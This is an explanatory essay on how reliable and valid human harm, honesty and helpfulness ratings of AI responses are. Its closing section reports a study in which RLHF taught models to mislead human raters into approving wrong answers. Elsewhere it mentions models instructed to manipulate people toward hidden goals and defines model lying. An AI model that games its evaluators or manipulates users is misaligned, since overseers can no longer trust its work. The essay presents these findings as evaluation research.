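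The proportional odds assumption is that the odds differ by the same factor at every threshold. C and D violate it because D's answers are less likely than C's to score above 1 but more likely to score above 3. An analyst can let the difference vary by threshold, but then the model no longer produces a single winner. Ordinal models don't require equal steps between ratings, but they can't be used to determine how much worse a grave harm is than a moderate one.

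In practice, linear and ordinal models often agree. In *Know Your Audience* (2024), people rated their experience of reading plain-language summaries of research, and the two models gave similar p-values. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) used expert ratings of simulated counselling, and ordinal models supported the direction of the original findings. Neither study measured harm. Harm scores are often mostly 1s, with a few severe cases at the other end of the scale, so the spacing of the categories could matter more for them.

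### Does a longer scale help?

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came in equal numbers from six existing tests, which covered toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, chatbot answers, summaries and sentence similarity. Each student used all three scales, in random order. Six language models also scored the items.

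| Scale | ICC, all 12 people | ICC, six women | ICC, six men | ICC, human average with model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.933 | 0.904 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.932 | 0.836 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.920 | 0.898 | 0.840 |

The human reliability figures appear to be for the panel's average rating, since the figure for all twelve people is higher than the figure for either half. A single rater's reliability would then be about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 on the three scales, by the Spearman-Brown formula.

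Overall, people and models agreed best on the 0–5 scale, though its lead over 0–100 was small. The best scale varied by task, and was 0–100 for sentence similarity and 0–10 for chatbot answers. On toxicity, the task closest to safety rating, which had only 25 items, the 0–5 scale had an ICC of 0.862, against 0.832 and 0.834 for the other two scales.

Much of the poor result for 0–10 came from the men. Agreement among the six women was practically the same on 0–5 and 0–10, while agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 to 0.836. In a group that small, one or two people who used the 0–10 scale differently could have caused the drop. Li and colleagues also allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 3.5 out of 5 as easily as 7 out of 10. Their experiment therefore compared ranges of numbers and did not test whether raters do better with five categories or eleven.

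The useful number of categories may depend on the question. When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted their Rasch model to human ratings of hate speech, they merged answer options to improve the scale. The question about insults kept four levels and the one about humiliation kept three, but those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were reduced to two. Raters may be able to distinguish more levels of insult than of calls for genocide.

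Older work sometimes favoured continuous scales. *Understanding the Impact of Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2020) compared rating formats across separate groups of 40 crowd workers and found more consistent ratings with continuous scales than with Likert scales or rankings. The experiment predates ChatGPT and concerned dialogue quality, so it is weak guidance for rating harm today.

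### Yes/no labels and five-point scores

*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) compared yes/no labels with a five-point scale while checking an automated judge. Native speakers of four Indian languages and the judge scored the same 100 responses per language from 1 (a clear refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). The researchers then counted every score of 3 or more as unsafe and recalculated Cohen's kappa.

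| Language | Kappa, five points | Kappa, safe/unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Bengali | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Punjabi | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Marathi | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The table shows the effect of merging categories after people had given their ratings. Nobody in this study answered a yes/no question, and people who had to choose "safe" or "unsafe" might have drawn the line somewhere other than 3.

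Merging categories can only raise percent agreement or leave it unchanged, because raters who already matched still match. Kappa can rise or fall. Suppose two raters both give a 1 to 40 responses and a 5 to 20. On another 20, one rater gives a 1 and the other a 2, and on a further 20, one gives a 4 and the other a 5. Within each of these two sets, each rater gives the higher score half the time. Ordinary kappa treats these near misses as full disagreements and comes to 0.38. If scores are merged into two categories, below 3 and 3 or above, the near misses become agreements and kappa is 1. Now suppose the raters agree on 40 ones and 40 twos, and on the last 20 responses one gives a 2 and the other a 3, again with each rater higher half the time. The same cut-off lowers kappa from 0.66 to −0.11, because every disagreement crosses it.

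In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rated prompts as completely safe, uncertain but safe, uncertain but harmful, or completely harmful. They disagreed mostly between neighbouring categories, but kappa was only 0.55 after the researchers reduced the labels to safe and harmful. Kappa would have been 1 if annotators had never disagreed about whether a prompt was safe or harmful. The middle categories record doubt rather than mild harm, so reducing this scale to two labels discards how certain annotators were, whereas reducing a severity scale discards how severe they judged the harm to be.

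Comparing kappas between formats is risky even when no categories are merged. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, two annotators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a prompt was harmful, with a kappa of 0.820. For the final label, which also covered the type of harm, they agreed less often (91.0%) but kappa was higher, at 0.888. With more categories, raters are less likely to match by chance, so the same rate of agreement gives a higher kappa.

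The price of a yes/no label is severity. The main result in *IndicSafeEval* is the share of responses that the automated judge scored 4 or 5. From the paper's breakdown of scores, it is possible to work out the shares for a cut-off of 3 as well, averaged over the four languages:

| Model | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat | 48% | 39% |
| Sarvam-M | 75% | 70% |
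| Gemma3-4B | 80% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 78% |

Llama-3.1-8B is second safest with a cut-off of 4 but second worst with a cut-off of 3, because it often complied partially, which earned a 3 and so counts as unsafe only at the lower cut-off. The agreement figures don't show which cut-off to trust, since Mondal and colleagues calculated the safe/unsafe kappas at 3 and the main result at 4. For Punjabi, people and the judge agreed perfectly at 3, but at 4 people counted 68 of 100 responses as unsafe and the judge counted 72.

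A compromise is to ask several yes/no questions and add up the answers. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) does this with five criteria, giving a total from 0 to 5. A reader can trace each lost point to a specific failure. But using the total again means assuming that the steps are equal, because a response that fails only one criterion scores 4, whichever one it is.

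### Do different groups use the scale in the same way?

Averaging ratings also means assuming that everyone uses the categories in the same way. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) examined this assumption with AI-generated images in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. Crowd raters scored the images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), and trained raters labelled them safe or unsafe under written guidelines. The researchers divided the crowd raters into 30 groups by ethnicity, generation and gender.

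For each group, they calculated how often images with a given score were unsafe under the guidelines. Suppose two groups gave these results:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X, share unsafe | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Group Y, share unsafe | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 80% |

In group X, each higher score indicates more danger. In group Y, scores of 1, 2 and 3 all indicate the same amount of danger, but in an average, a 3 would still count as two points worse than a 1.

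In the real data, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the weakest link between higher scores and more danger, but they separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups did. When Mishra and colleagues used the rest of the crowd's scores as the benchmark instead of the guidelines, groups of Black raters had the lowest results on both measures. The researchers suggest that the guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalised groups better than the crowd's judgement does. They did not test that explanation, but the change in results is a good reason not to treat a low figure as proof of careless rating.

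Psychometricians call the underlying requirement measurement invariance. A scale is invariant if people from different groups who perceive the same amount of harm can be expected to give the same score. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, describe it as a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. In a simple linear form:

score = ν + λ × harm + error

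The intercept ν is a group's expected score when harm is zero, and the loading λ is the number of points its scores rise for each unit of harm. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of water and energy saving, explains the usual sequence of tests. Configural invariance means that the same questions cluster together in every group. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, which allows researchers to compare relationships between variables. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, which researchers need before they can compare group averages. Researchers fit the three models in turn and check whether each new restriction makes the fit noticeably worse.

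When the same panel rates both C and D, a higher ν cancels out of the difference between them, as a rater's severity does. But if one panel's λ is half as large as another's, the difference between the models is also half as large. Comparing that difference across panels therefore requires equal loadings (λ), and comparing average harm also requires equal intercepts (ν). In the study by Ford and colleagues, separate panels rated English and Spanish answers, so a claim that a model is more harmful in one language depends on scalar invariance between the two panels.

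Mishra and colleagues did not estimate loadings or intercepts, so their results raise doubts about invariance but are not a formal test of it. Such a test normally requires several questions about each response. With only one question, a panel with a higher intercept ν looks the same as a panel that sincerely finds everything more harmful.

### Scores or pairwise choices?

Asking which of two responses is better avoids part of this problem, because a rater who adds a point to every score still picks the same winner. The best recent comparison of the two formats, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), used Chinese paintings rather than safety ratings. Fifteen experts judged 150 paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The researchers converted each expert's judgements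 into rankings and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. It averaged 0.795 for pairwise choices and 0.697 for scores. Agreement was still higher for pairwise choices when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

The drawback is that pairwise choices have no zero point. Analysts commonly convert them into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model:

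P(C beats D) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − d))

Pairwise comparisons depend only on the difference between the two models' strengths, c and d, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. If C's answers all deserve a 4 for harm and D's a 5, C wins every comparison, just as it would if they deserved 1s and 2s. Zhao and colleagues got around this by anchoring their pairwise ranking to paintings whose scores the experts agreed on, which placed it on the 1–5 scale. Safety evaluators could do the same with responses whose harmfulness is well established.

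The clinicians in the study by Elhassan and colleagues also used both formats on the same medical answers. In 46.0% of roughly 5,160 votes, the clinician did not give the preferred answer a higher harmlessness score than the rejected one. Most of these were ties, and the preferred answer scored lower in only 4.0% of all votes. When the two scores differed, clinicians preferred the answer they had scored as safer about 93% of the time. One overall impression may have shaped both judgements, but the data suggest that preferences often carry no information about harmlessness and seldom contradict the harmlessness scores.

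### What ties and forced choices hide

If raters must pick a winner, a barely noticeable difference counts as much as an obvious one. Suppose model C's answer is safer than model D's in 30 of 100 pairs, less safe in 10, and equally safe in the other 60. Raters who guess on the equal pairs will give C about 60% of the wins. If they can declare a tie and the evaluator drops the ties, C's share rises to 75%. Readers can't tell from either percentage that most of the pairs were equal.

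Graded choices preserve some of this information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use remembered details about people, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The last two percentages imply 34 of 46 and 17 of 29 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance, but 12 of the 29 slight preferences did not last.

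Allowing ties creates disagreements because raters differ in how much better an answer must be before they choose it. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and another chose a winner. When two annotators both chose a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

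It is also unclear whether a tie means that two models are similar in quality. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. Draws made up 30–40% of votes and were more common for very easy or highly objective questions, but hardly more common between models with similar ratings. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) also used Arena data but found more ties between similar models, with a median tie rate of 21.1% for closely matched pairs and 11.4% across pairs of models. The overall rates in the two studies differ so much that they may not have counted the same votes as ties.

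For safety, the more serious problem is that a tie can mean either that both answers are harmless or that both are equally dangerous. Some evaluators therefore split the tie option in two. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, lets listeners choose "Both Good" or "Both Bad". Another solution is to collect scores as well. For *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere had annotators score each response from 1 to 5 before choosing between them, which shows when even the preferred response was poor.

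A "both bad" option helps only if its definition includes dangerous responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human preferences, lets annotators mark a pair as having no valid response, but only if both responses are very unhelpful. Two clear, accurate sets of instructions for making a poison would not meet that definition, so an annotator following it would have to pick the better one.

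## Does a harmfulness score measure harm?

Raters who all mark answers down for rudeness will agree closely on any rating scale, but their scores won't measure harm. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure, in this case harm. Psychologists worked out how to approach it in the 1950s, when they had to defend tests of anxiety and intelligence.

### A network of expected relations

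An employer who tests applicants by asking them to move wooden blocks around only needs to know whether the scores predict job performance. Researchers have no comparable outcome against which to check a test of anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed that researchers set out how they expect a property such as anxiety to relate to other things, including things they can observe. They called these relations a nomological network. The better a test's scores fit the network, the stronger the case that the test measures the property.

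In their invented example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with students' career aims, so ambition looks like a poor explanation.

A theoretical network for harm might include the prediction that people who follow high-scoring answers end up worse off than people who follow low-scoring ones. Adding a dangerous error to an answer should raise its score, but changing the answer's length or politeness should make little difference.

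Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how much of a score reflects the property being measured, instead of declaring a test valid. For example, if harm by definition has nothing to do with politeness, but harm scores correlate at 0.40 with politeness, then at least 16% (0.40²) of the reliable variation in the scores reflects something other than harm. If the scores also correlate at 0.60 with a good measure of injury, harm accounts for at least 36% (0.60²) of that variation, though this lower bound is tentative because the injury measure has flaws too. Harm's share would then be between 36% and 84%.

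Expert ratings need to be validated too. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who calls a patient rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. That rating is an imperfect sample of the patient's behaviour, and a test may measure rigidity just as well. People must also share a network, meaning a theory that links the concept to what they can observe, before they can agree on the evidence. Suppose harm scores correlate highly with insults. An evaluator who counts insults as harm will take this as evidence that the scores are valid, while one who counts only injuries will take it as evidence that they are not.

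In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) extended the theory to the use of scores. He argued that validity applies to how scores are interpreted and acted on, so the same scores can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Ratings of two models' replies to 50 prompts might support the claim that model A is less harmful than model B on similar prompts, but not a decision to offer A to teenagers. Messick names two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means the measure leaves out part of the property, as when raters judge a single reply and miss harm that builds up over weeks. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the property affects the scores, such as a chatty style.

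Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even in psychology, few researchers quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### What can "harmful" mean?

Before testing a network, evaluators have to decide what they mean by harm. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt a framework from political science that separates four levels:

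| Level | What it contains | Harmfulness as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the word | Injury, insult, illegality, bad influence |
| Systematized concept | One explicit definition, tied to things people can observe | Physical injury to an ordinary adult who follows the response, as indicated by wrong doses, missing warnings or missed emergencies |
| Measurement instrument | The procedure for producing scores | Written guidelines, three nurses, a five-point scale and a rule for combining scores |
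| Measurements | The scores | 2, 3 and 1 |

Their example is text that demeans social groups. A longer version from 2025 narrows this to specific patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Annotators count each pattern, and the total is the score. A critic can then dispute the definition, for example because the list omits common slurs, or the procedure, for example because annotators missed half the comparisons.

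Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers usually jump from the first level to the third. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping. Crowd workers for both tests received only a broad definition of stereotyping, so they had to rely on their own understandings, which could contradict one another.

The same thing can easily happen with a question such as "How harmful is this response?" It could refer to at least five properties, and they come apart in simple cases:

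| Invented response | Severity if someone follows it | Likelihood that someone follows it | Offensiveness | Policy violation | Usefulness to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite answer giving ten times the safe dose of a painkiller | High | High | None | Depends on the policy | None |
| Advice to stop heart medication, buried among safer suggestions | High | Low | None | Depends on the policy | None |
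| Crude joke about a nationality, written on request | Low | Low | High | Yes | None |
| Poison recipe without its key ingredient | Low | Low | None | Yes | Low |
| Convincing scam email | Medium | High | None | Yes | High |

A rater thinking of offensiveness would rank the joke first, and one thinking of policy might score the useless recipe as high as the scam email. Raters may therefore disagree because they are scoring different properties.

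Safety studies define harm in different ways. The *IndicSafeEval* scale measures compliance with a harmful request, so a complete but useless recipe could score 5. The overall verdict in DICES combines several kinds of harm into one label. Neither choice is wrong, but a reader who sees "unsafe" in both papers could assume the results are comparable.

The three psychiatrists who rated mental-health responses for Jafari and colleagues scored severity and likelihood separately, which is clearer. But averaging the two scores can give the same result for advice that few people would call equally harmful. Advice that could kill, but that a user would have to ignore obvious safety cues to act on, scores 1 (the worst score) for severity and 4 for likelihood, an average of 2.5. Advice that wastes a little time, but that users are almost certain to follow, scores 4 for severity and 1 for likelihood,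 so it also averages 2.5.

An explicit definition doesn't settle which kind of harm matters most. Wallach and colleagues say their framework won't solve every problem and will often expose an evaluation's shortcomings. A written definition is useful in practice because patients, lawyers or members of a targeted group can criticise it more easily than a finished set of scores.

### Harm and helpfulness, each measured twice

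*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) expresses part of this theory as a table of correlations. Researchers measure at least two properties, each by at least two methods. The table provides convergent evidence if different methods of measuring the same property agree, and discriminant evidence if measures of different properties agree less, even when they share a method.

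Suppose raters score 200 pieces of financial advice for harmlessness and helpfulness. (Using harmlessness instead of harm keeps all the correlations positive.) In a separate trial, volunteers read the advice and manage a simulated budget. Researchers record how much money the volunteers avoid losing, as the measure of harmlessness, and how many of their own goals they reach, as the measure of helpfulness. Good results might look like this, with reliabilities in brackets:

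| | Harmlessness, rated | Helpfulness, rated | Harmlessness, trial | Helpfulness, trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, rated | (0.80) | | | |
| Helpfulness, rated | 0.35 | (0.80) | | |
| Harmlessness, trial | **0.60** | 0.20 | (0.75) | |
| Helpfulness, trial | 0.20 | **0.55** | 0.30 | (0.75) |

The figures in bold are correlations between two methods of measuring the same property. Campbell and Fiske's first three requirements are that these correlations be clearly above zero, higher than the two values of 0.20, where both the property and the method differ, and higher than 0.35 and 0.30, where two properties share a method. The fourth is that the properties relate to one another in the same pattern throughout the table. Checking that takes at least three properties, because two properties have only one relationship between them.

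Suppose the correlation between the two ratings is 0.75 instead of 0.35, while the bold figures drop to 0.25 and 0.30. The raters still agree with one another, since the reliabilities haven't changed. But their harmlessness scores correlate much more strongly with their helpfulness scores than with what happened to the volunteers' money, so they may be scoring how good the advice sounds.

Results this bad have occurred in practice. Campbell and Fiske reprint a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's character and also took a word-association test. The children's ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, nearly as high as the reliability of either rating. Their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by the test.

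The second method has to be very different from the first. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with a continuum in between. A second panel using the same rubric is close to the reliability end, and so is an automated judge using that rubric, because it may reward the same polished style. Stanford AIMS Lab notes in its chapter that if every test uses one format, nobody can separate the property from the format, and safety evaluators who collect only ratings have this problem.

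### Halo or real co-occurrence?

The halo effect is the oldest known example of a method distorting scores. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which seemed too high to reflect the teachers' actual qualities. A rater who likes a teacher or a chatbot's answer may give high marks for everything.

Campbell and Fiske suggest treating each rater as a separate method. In a large 1937 study of the halo effect, one rater's scores for different traits generally correlated more strongly than different raters' scores for the same trait. The psychiatrists' ratings show the same pattern. Severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, but agreement between psychiatrists, measured by ICC(2,1), was only 0.186 for severity and 0.161 for likelihood.

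That comparison is slightly unfair, because ICC(2,1) is also lower when some raters are harsher than others. Ignoring those differences would raise the two coefficients to at most about 0.37 and 0.35, given the psychiatrists' average scores and assuming they used whole numbers. The same differences may inflate the 0.914 correlation. Rater C gave the highest average score on both harm scales and rater B the lowest, which raises the correlation if it pools all three raters' scores. Without that effect, it would still be at least about 0.85.

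Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists relied on one overall impression of risk. The two kinds of harm could also occur together in the responses. For example, confident, detailed bad advice may be both more dangerous and more persuasive than vague bad advice.

A third explanation is that the top level of both harm scales describes a harmless response, so a harmless response should get a 5 on each. Suppose 80 of 100 responses are harmless, and the other 20 score 3 or 4 on each scale, with five responses for each of the four combinations. Severity and likelihood are uncorrelated among the 20 harmful responses, but across all 100 they correlate at 0.88. The psychiatrists' harm scores were mostly near the top of the scale, so the same effect may explain much of the 0.914 correlation. Recalculating it without the responses that scored 5 on both scales would help to show how much.

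Other parts of the rubric overlap too. An incorrect statement gets the lowest score for correctness if it risks serious harm, so the lowest correctness score depends on severity by definition. Pointing users to crisis lines counts towards the top score for severity, and recommending professional care counts towards a high score for boundaries.

The correlation between the empathy and boundaries scores is stronger evidence that scores depend on the rater. It was 0.397 for rater A, 0.901 for rater B and 0.051 for rater C. All three read the same 360 responses, so a real tendency for warm responses to state their limits can't explain the differences.

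Halo is a natural explanation for rater B's correlation of 0.901, but C's correlation of 0.051 doesn't show that C was better at distinguishing the two qualities. C gave nearly every response the same score for boundaries, and a score that barely varies usually has little correlation with anything. The raters also used different standards for boundaries. In the interviews, C reported giving high marks only when a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A required only that a response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Warm responses might often meet A's standard but seldom C's.

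To separate halo from real co-occurrence, evaluators can give each question to a different panel. One panel scores only severity, another scores only likelihood, and no single impression can shape both scores. Unreliable scores lower the correlation between the panels, so it needs a correction:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

If the reliabilities are 0.37 and 0.35, an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.83 after correction, which would suggest that more severe harms really do tend to be more likely. An observed correlation of 0.10 becomes only 0.28, in which case halo or the wording of the rubric would better explain a figure like 0.914. Marsh et al. use an extended version of Campbell and Fiske's framework with latent correlations, which allow for measurement error in a similar way.

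### Harmful to whom?

Safety raters usually know little about the user and, as one of the psychiatrists pointed out, may each imagine a different person. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to eat slightly less and exercise more is fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

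Their experiment measured how much this information changes safety scores. They used Reddit posts to write health and finance questions that anyone might ask, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented users of low, medium and high vulnerability, describing each with 14 facts such as income and health. OpenAI's o3 model, rather than a person, scored every answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for each relevant profile.

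| Mean safety score | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

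The same answers scored about two points lower for highly vulnerable users than for a generic user. The best and worst models differed by at most half a point within any one column, so in this study the user's vulnerability affected scores far more than the choice of model did.

A score given without a user profile may still be accurate as an average. Suppose 80% of people asking for health advice have low vulnerability, 15% medium and 5% high. GPT-5's average across them would be 5.1, the same as its score for a generic user. But one person in 20 would get advice that scores 3.0. In Messick's terms, 5.1 might be valid as a description of typical users but not as a reason to think the advice is safe for everyone.

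In a second experiment, the questions included one, three or five facts about the user, so the models could adapt their advice. For highly vulnerable users, scores rose from about 3 to almost 4, still roughly a point below the score without a profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users thought they would be most likely to mention, though the two lists largely overlapped.

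The main weakness is that nobody compared o3's scores with expert judgements, as Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge. They treat the consistent pattern across models and topics as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable, but o3 scored everything, so a consistent bias would produce the same pattern. A profile full of debt and illness might lower the score for any advice, however suitable. Researchers could check this by having o3 score answers that experts wrote for each vulnerable user, which should score well.

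The profiles also exaggerate the contrast between users, because the professionals were told to give highly vulnerable users several compounding risks. There were also only three profiles per level for each theme. The two-point drop is therefore not an estimate of how far human raters would change their scores. Still, the experiment is a good reason to run the same comparison with human raters, and to tell them which user to have in mind.

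### Do harm ratings predict harm?

The most convincing evidence that a harm score measures harm would be that it predicts harm. Responses that raters call dangerous should hurt more people, or give more help to an attacker, than responses they call safe. Ford, Jafari, Bentley, Aroyo and their colleagues collected ratings of responses but did not measure what would happen if someone acted on those responses, so we can't tell from their data whether a response scored 4 does more damage than one scored 2.

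The closest evidence from psychiatry is a meta-analysis, cited by Jafari and colleagues, in which clinical judgement predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance. Predicting what a patient will do differs from judging a chatbot's reply, but a likelihood-of-harm score also requires raters to forecast someone's behaviour, with only a short message to go on. Raters can still see that encouraging self-harm is worse than suggesting a crisis line without knowing which user will act on a reply.

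Serious harm is also rare, which makes predictions hard to test. Suppose a bad type of reply raises the chance of a grave outcome from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. A trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. No ethics committee would allow researchers to give people the bad reply, so they would have to rely on records of real conversations. In those records, vulnerable users may both receive different replies and face higher risks regardless of the reply.

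Milder harms are easier to study. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes nine experiments with 10,101 participants. The researchers counted how often a model used manipulative cues and measured how far participants changed their beliefs or behaviour compared with a control group that read static information cards. In one condition, they instructed the model to use particular cues in pursuit of a hidden goal. Using both measures distinguishes failed attempts at manipulation from successful ones.

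Evaluators could use a similar design to test human ratings. Raters would score each conversation for harm without knowing how it affected the participant, and the evaluators would check whether higher scores went with larger changes in belief or worse decisions. To test ratings of how much a response would help an attacker, they could ask volunteers to attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task using responses with different scores. A weak correlation could be due to unreliable ratings, which can't predict any outcome well.

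Messick accepts that some forms of evidence may be unavailable, in which case the others matter more. For harm ratings, an easy substitute is to edit the responses. An evaluator could take 50 flawed answers and write two new versions of each, one that corrects the dangerous error but keeps the tone, and one that keeps the error but makes the tone ruder. Different raters would score each version, so that nobody could compare them. If correcting the error lowers the average harm score by 1.5 points and rudeness raises it by 0.1, the raters are responding mainly to danger. If the two changes are 0.6 and 0.5, more polite answers could improve a model's safety score almost as much as correcting dangerous errors.

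## Can raters tell whether a response is honest or helpful?

An editing experiment works because the evaluator knows which answers contain the dangerous error, but raters normally don't know this. They can see a response's tone, length, fluency and confidence, and whether it agrees with the user. But honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness depend partly on things outside the text, so raters have to infer these qualities from what they can see.

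### One sentence, four verdicts

A response is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches what the model represents as true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as stating something that differs from one's belief, intending someone else to accept it as true. They do not address whether models believe things as people do. They treat the answer a model gives consistently, when nobody is pressing it to say something else, as its belief.

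Suppose an online shop's chatbot tells a customer that the manufacturer has never recalled a certain heater. There are four possibilities:

| Model's answer to a neutral question | Safety records | The chatbot's statement |
|---|---|---|
| No recall | No recall | Honest and true |
| No recall | Recall in 2024 | Honest but false |
| Recall in 2024 | Recall in 2024 | Dishonest and false |
| Recall in 2024 | No recall | Dishonest but true |

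The customer reads the same sentence in every case. A rater who looks up the safety records can find out whether it is true, but not whether it is honest.

Helpfulness depends on what happens to the user after reading the response. A true statement about a heater does not help a customer who asked because the heater smells of burning and who then decides to keep using it. Raters can predict such effects but rarely observe them.

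### How tone affects the score

If a model's confident answers are usually right, confidence is a reasonable clue to the truth. If they aren't, a preference for confident answers adds construct-irrelevant variance, one of Messick's two threats to validity. Suppose an evaluator writes a true and a false version of one answer, each in a confident and a hesitant tone, and raters score all four for truthfulness from 1 to 5:

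| | Confident | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| True | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| False | 3.9 | 2.9 |

True responses score 0.6 points higher than false ones, and confident responses score 1.0 point higher than hesitant ones. The variance of the four averages is 0.34, of which truth contributes 0.09 and tone 0.25, so 74% of the variance is unrelated to truthfulness. The false response written confidently also scores higher than the true one written hesitantly.

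Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran a similar experiment with real raters. They instructed language models to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and collected 1,500 responses, including some in other styles. One group of crowd workers scored overall quality, a second marked errors and a third rated how assertive each response was. The researchers also checked 300 responses themselves for each type of error.

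The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers, and the gap was largest for assertive responses. The crowd workers reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality, but this doesn't show which caused which, since better answers may also sound more assertive. The comparison of error counts is better evidence of bias, though Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased.

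In a separate test, raters saw some responses taken from a different prompt. These were irrelevant but no less accurate. Raters had instructions to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but they still reported more factual errors in these responses, which looks like a halo effect.

Length can mislead people too. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) reports experiments with multiple-choice and short-answer questions in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

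### Convincing but wrong

A developer who trains a model on ratings may therefore teach it to be convincing instead of correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually involves a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate a response. In one task, a model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program. The raters judged responses to 250 questions per task without knowing whether a response came from before or after training.

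| Task and training signal | Change in approval (points) | Wrong responses approved before training | Wrong responses approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the first row's setting, raters choosing between two possible answers were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they weren't making less effort.

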